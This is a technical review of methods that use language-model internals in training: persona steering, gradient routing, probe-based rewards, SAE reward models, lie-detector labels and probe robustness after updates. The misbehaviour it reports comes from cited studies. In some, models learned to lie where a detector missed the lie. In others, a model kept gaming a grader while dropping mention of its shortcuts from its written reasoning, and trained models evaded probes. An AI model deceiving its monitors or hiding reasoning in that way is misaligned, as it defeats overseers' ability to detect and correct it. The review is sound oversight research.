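Researchers usually check whether a steered model remains coherent and keeps its score on knowledge tests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured whether steered models refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

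| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination, partly because the hallucination data had itself weakened refusals. After training on sycophantic data without steering, the same Llama model complied with only 8.2% of the harmful requests.

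With sycophancy, the side effects were inconsistent. Steering raised Llama's compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered it slightly on another set of unsafe prompts. In the largest Qwen model, compliance rose from 42% to 59% on that second set but didn't change overall on HarmBench. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series, so they didn't reveal these shifts. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the small changes uncertain. The large changes in the table still show that a persona vector can affect behaviour other than the trait it is named for.

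### Giving a concept its own part of the network

Gradient routing allows the model to learn an unwanted concept but controls where it does so. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace an activation a with

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient. For any mask m, x equals a, so the model's output doesn't change. The gradient that reaches a is multiplied by m. By setting m to 0 outside a chosen region whenever a training example involves the concept, a developer confines what the model learns from that example to the region, and can delete the region later.

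Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology to a small set of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and then tried to restore the knowledge with two virology examples. The loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 words from the loss barely changed the result, so related knowledge had collected in the same neurons.

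Routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, routing removed a topic more thoroughly than filtering did when some stories about it were unlabelled. But routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data routed. The method also has to start early, since both experiments trained the language models from scratch.

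### Splitting an update by feature

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed a more general form of control. At present, a model learns either everything a training example teaches or nothing. Goodfire wants to list the changes an example would cause, expressed in terms of SAE features, and let a developer choose which ones the model learns.

The listing uses the attribution formula with the training loss as the output measure. For feature i, with activation f_i and decoder direction d_i, the score is the average over tokens of

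f_i × (d_i · ∂L/∂h).

Goodfire's example is a text that does basic maths in pirate speech. Suppose the maths feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, the pirate feature has direction (0, 1) and activation 1, and the gradient is (−0.3, −0.5). The scores are −0.6 and −0.5. Both are negative, so strengthening either feature would lower the loss, and an ordinary update would tend to strengthen both. In Goodfire's real decomposition, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

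A developer could then ask for the maths without the pirate speech, or a language model could make such choices for each example by following written principles. However, the list omits anything the SAE doesn't capture. The formula also multiplies by the feature's activation, so it scores any feature that is inactive on the text as zero, even if later training would activate it.

Choosing which components to keep is harder than listing them. Goodfire says that the obvious method, deleting the pirate component and training on (−0.3, 0), fails because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath adds in the interview that many parts of a model support pirate speech, so if a developer blocks the gradient halfway through the model, it will use a later part.

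Grant and colleagues, some of whom work at Goodfire, tested this directly. While training on evil data without steering, they removed the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer and token. After one pass through the data, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Later layers can't explain this, because the researchers removed the component there too, so the model must have acquired the trait through other directions.

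Goodfire concludes that developers should change what the model has an incentive to learn, rather than fight gradient descent by blocking changes that the data still rewards. The essay says that algorithms for selecting updates exist but doesn't describe them, and it names preventative steering, CAFT and gradient routing among its inspirations. Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, later grouped steering, filtering and reward changes under one principle, which they call explaining away. Each method accounts for the unwanted concept in some other way, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. They add that the principle also works in reverse, so steering against a *desired* trait during training makes the weights learn more of it.

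### How strong an intervention has to be

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a version that is easier to test. Getting around an intervention only has to be harder than the extra work of learning the acceptable solution instead of the unwanted one. Suppose a model would need 100 steps to learn an unwanted solution and 120 to learn an acceptable one. An intervention that takes 30 steps to get around should be enough to make the model learn the acceptable solution, which takes only 20 extra steps. Nanda cites CAFT, which he helped develop, as evidence, though he says only that it "seems to somewhat work".

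The code-switching results fit this explanation well, since a model can imitate answers in one language without preparing to switch to another. The penalty worked even though its full gradient passed through the features, which counts against any general claim that such penalties must fail. The explanation also fits the failure of gradient removal on evil data, because those answers were evil throughout and the model had no harmless way to predict them.

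The BLOCK-EM results show that the condition also depends on how long training runs. An acceptable solution was available, which was to give bad advice about money and behave normally elsewhere. The penalty was enough to favour that solution for one pass through the data, but longer training undid this. In the example, the model that settles on the acceptable solution at step 120 keeps changing after that. If the unwanted solution would fit the data even slightly better, training still pushes the model towards it. A developer therefore needs to test an intervention over at least as many steps as the real training run will take.

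Other results are difficult to reconcile with the advice not to fight gradient descent. Grant and colleagues reversed the gradient along the evil direction instead of removing it, so that every update pushed against the trait. Although this directly opposes gradient descent, the score after one pass was 0.5, and the method worked for a while where removing the gradient had failed. Training beyond one pass made the model incoherent. Preventative steering at high strength affects the gradient in a similar way to reversing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that their penalty balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering did, although Goodfire describes steering as the method that avoids a fight.

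The principle would be more useful if developers could tell beforehand which interventions count as fighting. Grant and colleagues offer a partial test that requires no training. They add the steering vector to the original model, run it on the training data, and check whether the gradient along the trait's direction changes from strengthening the trait to weakening it. The test correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but a "sycophantic" vector would do little to protect against evil. For hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient changed strongly in the right direction, but steering lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. A bad result is a good reason to choose a different vector, but developers still have to confirm a good result by training the model and examining its answers.

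## Using features as rewards and preference labels

Penalties and edits act on a model's activations while it trains. A developer can instead use a readout to judge what the model writes, in place of the usual human raters or automatic graders. This is most attractive for qualities that take a lot of work to check, such as whether every claim in a long biography is true.

### From a score to an update

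In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x, and the readout gives each answer a score rᵢ. A common rule compares each score with the group's average r̄ and moves the weights along

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction that makes answer yᵢ more probable. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.5, so the multipliers are 0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2. The update pushes the first answer's probability up and the last two answers' probabilities down.

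The scores enter this formula only as multipliers, so no gradient passes through the readout. Training can therefore find high-scoring wording only by trial and error.

A preference label carries less information still, because it doesn't record how large the difference between the two scores was.

### Teaching a model to correct its false claims

Prasad and colleagues published a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) in February 2026 and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The roughly 20,000 training prompts call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. A typical answer contains about 65 checkable claims, of which about 15 are false.

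To get labels, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract nearly 5 million claims from the untrained model's answers and check each one twice with web search. They kept a label only if the two checks agreed. They then showed the untrained model each false claim and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. The model maintained 39% of the false claims and retracted only 13%. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but its corrections succeeded only 15% of the time.

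The researchers used these labels to fit four probes to the untrained model's activations:

- The localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe predicts whether the claim is false.
- The correction probe predicts whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe predicts whether a retraction withdraws the part that was wrong.

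The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, and the other three had 0.88. The probes are small attention networks that learn which tokens to weight, so they are more flexible than the linear probes described earlier.

The model in training is called the student, and a frozen copy of the original model runs beside it. One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
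2. The frozen copy processes those answers. The localisation and classification probes run on its activations and flag every claim whose predicted probability of being false is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the student writes 32 responses to each selected claim. Each response maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
4. The frozen copy processes the responses. It also answers written questions about them, such as whether the response is legible and specific.
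5. The correction or retraction probe scores each response, and the optimiser compares the 32 scores as described above.

The reward is −0.2 for an illegible response and 0 for one that is vague or maintains the claim. Otherwise, the reward for a correction is p, the probability that the correction probe assigns to success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The upper limit is lower if the correction isn't specific enough. The reward for a retraction is 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ kept within the same limits.

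The reward includes λ because retracting is easier than correcting, and the researchers wanted 60% corrections and 40% retractions. λ starts at zero and changes at each step by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). If half the responses are retractions, λ rises by 0.02. At λ = 0.2, a retraction with p = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.65 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46, so a correction with an even chance of success gets a higher reward.

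The published results show why this was necessary. Before training, the model corrected 4% of the false claims that the probes caught and properly retracted 13%. After 60 steps, it corrected 3% and retracted 50%. By step 360, the end of training, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%. The combined success rate was about the same at step 60 as at the end, and much of the later training replaced retractions with corrections, which are more useful to a reader.

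### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 new prompts and used Gemini to count the false claims. The best version made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The table divides this reduction into three parts, in percentage points.

| Set-up | Fewer errors in the first place | Corrections left in context | Direct repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the probes, corrections left in the text | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
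| Trained model, corrections kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections left in the text | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

For the best version, these percentages correspond to the following counts. The original model makes 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model makes 15.8 when it writes without interruption. If the probes run while it writes, and each correction stays in the text before the model continues, the number falls to 9.6. The corrections and retractions then fix a net 2.2 of these, leaving 7.4.

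Running the trained model on its own gives only the first 10 points. The other 48 require the probes to run during use. The first 10 are a side effect, because the rewards apply to the responses and not to the original answers. Practising corrections apparently made the model somewhat more careful in general.

The largest part, 35 points, comes from how corrected text affects what the model writes next. A correction prevents later claims from building on the error, and it may also make the model more cautious. The untrained model gains 26 points in the same way, although few of its corrections are good. With the same monitoring and a single response per flagged claim, training accounts for the difference between 31% and 57%. About 10 points of that difference come from fewer initial errors, 9 from corrections having a larger effect on later text, and 7 from better corrections. Choosing the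 best of 32 responses adds about one more point.

Little of the drop in false claims came from the model making fewer claims overall. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 for the original. With corrections in the text, it made about 59, or 7% fewer, while false claims fell by almost half.

### Costs and side effects

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,064, or about 90 times as much. This estimate assumes 32,768 responses per step and a price of $35 per 1,000 searches.

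This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to fit the probes. Gemini checked almost 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, this labeling would cost roughly $58,000. Including it, the saving for a single training run would be closer to a factor of six than ninety. The saving grows if the developer reuses the probes for further runs or for monitoring, as Prasad and colleagues do.

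Asking Gemma to grade the responses would also take little compute, but this worked poorly. In one test, the researchers drew 256 responses per claim from the untrained model. Choosing among them with the probes raised the success rate from 17% to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's written scores out of ten raised it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's written scores produced a model that made *more* false claims. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about the quality of a response that its written scores don't reflect. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, whereas Gemma gave its written scores without training on any.

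The trained model scored 2.0 points lower than the original on MMLU and within one point of it on nine other standard benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks may miss changes in ability. The original model scored 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark in this set-up, compared with 83.8 in Google's report, so many correct answers were probably marked wrong. In a blind comparison of complete answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

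The reward rules also have a side effect when the classification probe flags a true claim, which happens about once per answer. The untrained model maintained such claims 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0. It learned to treat every flag as correct, so a user who relies on its corrections will sometimes see a true statement withdrawn. The direct-repair figures already subtract this damage.

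The trained model can also retract true claims. In one example, it had invented some facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, and its retraction suggested that the case itself didn't exist. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real case, the model retracted the case's existence and then kept alternating between discussing the case and retracting it.

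### What a frozen copy can and cannot measure

RLFR is often described as training on a model's internals, but the internals belong to a different model from the one in training. Let h₀(x, y) be the original model's activations when it processes prompt x and text y, and let s be the probe's score. The student's expected reward is

J = Σ π(y|x) · s(h₀(x, y)),

with the sum running over all possible texts y. The student's weights affect J only through π(y|x), the probability of writing each text. Two students that write the same texts with the same probabilities earn the same reward, whatever their own activations look like.

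Suppose a student writes good and bad corrections equally often, and the frozen copy's probe scores the good ones 0.9 and the bad ones 0.2. The expected reward is 0.55. If the student's representation of bad corrections changes but its writing doesn't, the expected reward is still 0.55.

If the probe ran on the student's own activations, the same change could raise both the bad correction's score and the expected reward to 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't push the student toward such a change, since it treats scores as fixed numbers. But if the change happened for some other reason, the bad correction would then get the same reward as the good one. If the probe runs on a frozen copy instead, a given text's score stays the same throughout training.

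Because the reward comes from a frozen copy, it can't reflect anything present only in the student's activations. If the student has learned that a date is wrong and writes it anyway, the copy gives the same score as it would for an honest mistake. The copy also lacks any facts the student has learned since the copy was made.

This matters little for false claims, because a claim is true or false regardless of what its writer knows. It matters much more for deception, which depends on the writer's knowledge or intent, because a frozen copy, like an ordinary reward model, can respond to these only as far as they show in the text.

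RLFR therefore shows that one model's activations can supply a useful and inexpensive judgement of another model's writing. It gives much less evidence about what happens when training rewards changes to the activations being read. In Goodfire's summary of the work, Prasad and colleagues write that changing behaviour proved far easier for the model than changing representations. The experiment doesn't compare the two, because the student could not have increased its reward by changing its representations. This fits their finding that the reward probes still worked on the student's own activations, since training had not rewarded the student for defeating them.

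The student could still have learned to write text that the frozen copy's probes overrate. The probes gave one failed correction printed in the paper a reward of 0.785, so there were errors to exploit. Training still improved the corrections, and this is evidence for the method because Gemini graded the final results with web search and without the probes. The grading wasn't completely separate, because Gemini also labelled the probes' training data with the same prompts. An error that Gemini makes consistently would therefore appear in the labels, the rewards and the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

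The student's writing also stayed close to the original's, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token, so the probes were applied to text much like their training text. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer or stronger training might change the outcome.

### Reward models built from SAE features

RLFR uses probes for qualities that its designers chose in advance. A general reward model has to combine many qualities, and developers usually can't tell which ones it has learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes SARM, a reward model that computes the reward directly from SAE features.

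They build it in two stages. First, they train an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They use only the last token of each sentence, because a reward should depend on the meaning of a passage more than on single words. Then they discard all the layers above the SAE, freeze its encoder, and add a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward for an answer is

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

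where zᵢ is the activation of feature i on the answer's final token. They train the weights wᵢ and the remaining layers of the language model on about 80,000 preference pairs, with the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

After training, GPT-4o labels the features based on the texts that activate them. One feature labeled "ethical considerations" has a weight of 7.06 × 10⁻⁴, and one for harmful advice has a weight of −8.77 × 10⁻⁴. If an answer activates the first at 3 and the second at 1, together they contribute (3 × 7.06 − 8.77) × 10⁻⁴ = 12.4 × 10⁻⁴ to its score. A developer who wants to penalize harmful advice more can double the second weight, which lowers the contribution to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues made this kind of edit to a safety feature, scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while scores for other answers hardly changed.

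Because the reward is a sum, each term becomes a separate factor, exp(wᵢzᵢ/β), in the ideal language model trained on it, as in the analysis by Bhalla and colleagues. Each feature with a positive weight makes the texts that activate it more probable, whether or not the feature's label is right.

Some feature labels are doubtful. The texts that activate the "ethical considerations" feature include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A model trained on this reward might become more ethical, or it might end more answers with that line. Similarly, two of the three examples for a feature about calculations and programming end with a boxed final answer. SARM makes such problems easier to find because a developer can read the examples for the features with the largest weights before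 training begins.

SARM's transparency didn't reduce its accuracy. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones. A conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE's learned features improved the score beyond any effect of the extra parameters.

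This benchmark tests whether the reward model can rank stored answers. It doesn't test whether the reward model holds up when a language model searches for high-scoring answers, which is harder. The features may also change meaning during training. The encoder is frozen, but the layers below it train with the reward model, and their gradient passes through the encoder, so a feature can come to represent something different from what it did in the original Llama model. Zhang and colleagues are right to label the features after training, because earlier labels might no longer apply.

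### When lie-detector labels produce honesty

In RLFR, the reward favoured a false statement over a true one only when a probe made a mistake. Real preference data can favour false statements even without such mistakes, because people sometimes prefer a reassuring lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the effect of using a lie detector to help label such data in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

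The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the facts include a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the glitch, and the deceptive one says nothing unusual happened. For the detector, the researchers fitted a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the data.

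The simulated labeller recognises a lie only when the lie detector flags it, and then penalises the answer. The reward is 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie that the detector catches and 2 for a lie that it misses. With these values, the labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, its hit rate, then an average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

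The average reward for a lie is below the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever the detector's hit rate, t, is above one third. At a hit rate of 57%, for instance, a lie earns only 0.29 on average. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore learn to be honest, but one that could find those lies would earn 2 for each.

The researchers trained some models with DPO, using the stored pairs. They trained others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the group comparison described above. For GRPO, they first trained a separate reward model to imitate the labels, then used it to score the student's new answers. The table shows three of the trained models.

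| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Three conditions favoured honesty:

With GRPO, most models became honest when the detector caught well over 70% of lies, and overwhelmingly deceptive below that. Cundy and Gleave recommend catching more than 90%. The share of lies the detector catches depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. It caught roughly 68% of lies when set to wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 truthful answers, and 91% when set to wrongly flag about 1 in 100. A developer who strictly limits false alarms to save reviewers' time could therefore end up training a deceptive model instead of an honest one.

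DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic hit rates, and the share rose only gradually as the detector got worse. DPO training didn't let them try new answers and learn which ones scored well. GRPO training did, which explains how GRPO models could lie so often at a hit rate where lying didn't increase reward on average.

When the detector's hit rate was about 70%, a larger KL penalty β, which keeps the model closer to its honest starting point, brought deception down towards zero, while values below 0.05 left about 90% of answers deceptive. The formula for the ideal trained model explains this. Suppose the starting model is 100 times as likely to tell the truth as to tell a lie that the detector misses. The lie's reward is 1 higher than the truth's, so training multiplies the odds of lying by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds of a lie against the truth become 2.7 to 100,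 but with β = 0.2 they become 148 to 100. At a hit rate of about 90%, the KL penalty made much less difference, apparently because the labels contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

That last explanation suggests that these conditions could become stricter for more capable models. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model trained on the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences in GRPO, deception generally increased at a given hit rate. A larger reward model might likewise need fewer examples to learn that some lies are rewarded. However, detectors also tend to be more accurate on larger models, which has the opposite effect, and there was no clear trend across the three model sizes tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

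The detector scored stored answers using the original model and affected the student only through the resulting labels. It never had access to the student's activations. Running the detector on a frozen model was therefore not enough to prevent deception. Other studies have found models that kept an unwanted behaviour while the monitor used in training stopped flagging it.

RLFR probably avoided this outcome because its student gained nothing when a false claim went undetected. Its classification probe also missed about 40% of false claims, but the student received rewards only for its responses to flagged claims. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a missed lie earned twice as much reward as the truth. Developers therefore need to know both a detector's hit rate and how much reward the model receives when the detector misses.

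Cundy and Gleave's results come from one dataset, in which a lie is any answer that contradicts the background facts, and their study doesn't measure whether honest answers are also helpful. Weaker detectors may be good enough where the task itself doesn't favour the unwanted behaviour. For example, Cundy and Gleave mention an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by also using a linear probe for it when choosing among sampled answers.

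### The comparison with penalties on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Like a probe's score, this reasoning is evidence of how a model reached its answer, so it provides a second example of what happens when developers use such evidence in training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways to satisfy the grader without doing the task. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, measured by how often related wording appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions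 rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to 459. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

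This result only partly carries over to activations. The model samples the tokens of its written reasoning, so reinforcement learning can act on them directly. If two answers take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the one that doesn't gets a higher reward, and the update makes leaving it out more likely. Activations are fully determined by the text and the weights, so when both are fixed, a reward can't favour one version of the activations over another. A reward based on activations should therefore put less direct pressure on them than Google's penalty put on the reasoning.

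Google's penalty applied to the reasoning, while the shortcut was in the solution, so the model could change its reasoning and keep the shortcut. A readout from the student's own activations has the same weakness, since the activations can change while the answer stays the same. RLFR instead scored the correction that the user would read. To earn a higher score, the student had to write a different correction, which would be better as long as the probe was accurate.

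The protection therefore comes from scoring the behaviour itself, not from the frozen copy alone. If a developer used a frozen copy to score written reasoning for signs of shortcuts, the student could raise its reward by leaving out the telltale words, as it did in Google's run.

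## Whether the readings still work after training

A developer who trains on a probe and then audits the model with the same probe could be misled in the same way as someone who read only the penalised reasoning in Google's run. But an auditor with access to activations can fit new probes to the trained model and compare them with the old one.

### Scoring the trained model three ways

The comparison uses a frozen probe, a held-out probe and a retrained probe, together with a measure of behaviour that involves no probe at all:

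1. Before training, fit two probes for the concept on separate sets of labelled examples. Use one in training and keep the other out of it.
2. After training, collect the model's answers to new prompts and have people or an independent grader label them. The share of bad answers shows whether the model has improved.
3. Run both old probes on the trained model's activations for these answers and compute the AUROC of each.
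4. Fit a retrained probe to half of the labelled answers and compute its AUROC on the other half.

| Unwanted behaviour | Frozen probe | Held-out probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common | High | High | High | Real improvement, and the old probes still work |
| Less common | Low | Low | High | Real improvement with drift |
| As common as before | Low | High | High | Evasion of the training probe |
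| As common as before | Low | Low | High | Drift, or evasion that extends to other probes |
| Either | Low | Low | Low | Loss of the information, at least in a form that this kind of probe can read |

A control run helps to separate drift from evasion when both give the same scores. The developer trains a second copy of the model on the same data for the same number of steps, but without using the probe in training. Suppose the frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 on the control, and from 0.95 to 0.70 on the model trained on the probe. Drift then explains about 0.10 of the 0.25 fall, and the other 0.15 comes from using the probe in training.

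AUROC can also hide a failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe flags any answer that scores above 0. It scores two false answers at 2 and 1, and two true answers at −1 and −2. If training lowers every score by 3, the false answers score −1 and −2, and the true ones score −4 and −5. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. An auditor should also report the share of bad answers that the probe catches at its original threshold.

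Successful training makes the test less precise, because fewer bad answers remain to test on. With 11 bad answers among 100, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a fall of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

### What ordinary updates do to a probe

Developers often update their models for reasons unrelated to probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) benchmarks how these updates affect monitors that nobody trained against. It covers two kinds of update. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains the model on something new while keeping its original weights fixed. The usual method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and Duan's setting of rank 16, this means training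 about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four concepts: harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests a model should refuse. Each probe read one of six layers at the last token of the prompt. Duan then either quantised the models or trained adapters for general instructions, safety or the removal of personal data, and ran the unchanged probes on the updated models. Each combination of model, concept, update, layer and random seed counts as one case, giving 2,520 cases.

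| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation (8-bit and 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The remaining 720 cases repeat the LoRA tests with the adapter merged into the model's weights, and the results are almost identical. The fine-tuning results also come from just eight adapters, so the cases are less independent than their number suggests. But retraining the safety adapter with other seeds gave similar results, and the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large to be explained by the repeated cases or the small number of adapters.

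The damage also varied by concept. Across all updates, probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. This is partly because two of the adapters retrained how the model handles personal data. At strict thresholds, the damage was worse than AUROC suggests. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of positive examples they detected fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

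In most cases the information had moved rather than disappeared. Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cases and computed how much of the lost AUROC they regained:

recovery = (retrained − frozen) / (original − frozen).

If the original AUROC was 0.85, the frozen probe now scores 0.72, and the retrained probe scores 0.84, then retraining regains 0.12 of the 0.13 lost, a recovery of 0.92. The median recovery in the benchmark was 0.981.

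Duan also tested realignment, a repair that, unlike retraining the probe, needs no labels. The developer runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and fits a map A that brings the new activations close to the old ones. The developer then applies the old probe to Ah instead of to the new activation h. Suppose an update rotates all activations by 90 degrees, so that a text with the activation (2, 1) now has (−1, 2). The score from a probe with w = (1, 0) falls from 2 to −1. A map that rotates the activations back restores the score of 2.

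Of the 216 cases chosen for this experiment, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. But recovery was close to complete for the concepts whose probes had degraded most. Probes for personal data, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on learning the real correspondence between the two models.

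The realignment map is a way to reproduce what the old model would have computed, so it suits concepts in the prompt, such as personal data. Its use in audits is limited because it's less clearly suited to something the new model has learned to do that the old one didn't do. Duan's main tests all concern prompts. In 12 cases where probes read the model's responses, AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompts.

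Duan also trained a predictor to estimate, before anyone tests the updated model, which probes an update will damage. Checking the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing which cases to check. The predictor helped much less when it had to generalise from one of the two models to the other.

Fine-tuning doesn't always damage a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC, which started at about 0.9, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

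A probe can still work after such a rotation because its score depends only on the activation's component along w. In a simple model where the two classes form round clouds, the old probe keeps cos 30° = 87% of the separation between them after a 30-degree rotation. The probes in the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, slightly more than their angles predict, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to w.

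These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Tsatsos fitted his probes to XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts paired with safe ones that use the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers and found that the damage was concentrated in particular combinations of concept and layer.

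Thresholds were less reliable than AUROC. Tsatsos's probes gave false alarms on 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in another dataset.

There is less evidence on SAE features. Tsatsos summarises earlier work that took SAEs trained on a base model and applied them to its chat version. This worked almost as well as using an SAE trained on the chat version for Mistral-7B, but worked poorly for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another group found that features often remained relevant after chat training but fired in different patterns. So even if a developer keeps the same SAE, a feature's old threshold or label may no longer fit.

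Longer training can degrade probes more. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes for a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. As in Duan's experiment, a linear map with a constant shift restored the probes, here in all nine cases tested, but a pure rotation recovered only about half the loss. An old probe that stops working is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless a control run has shown how much drift to expect.

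### Training on a toxicity probe

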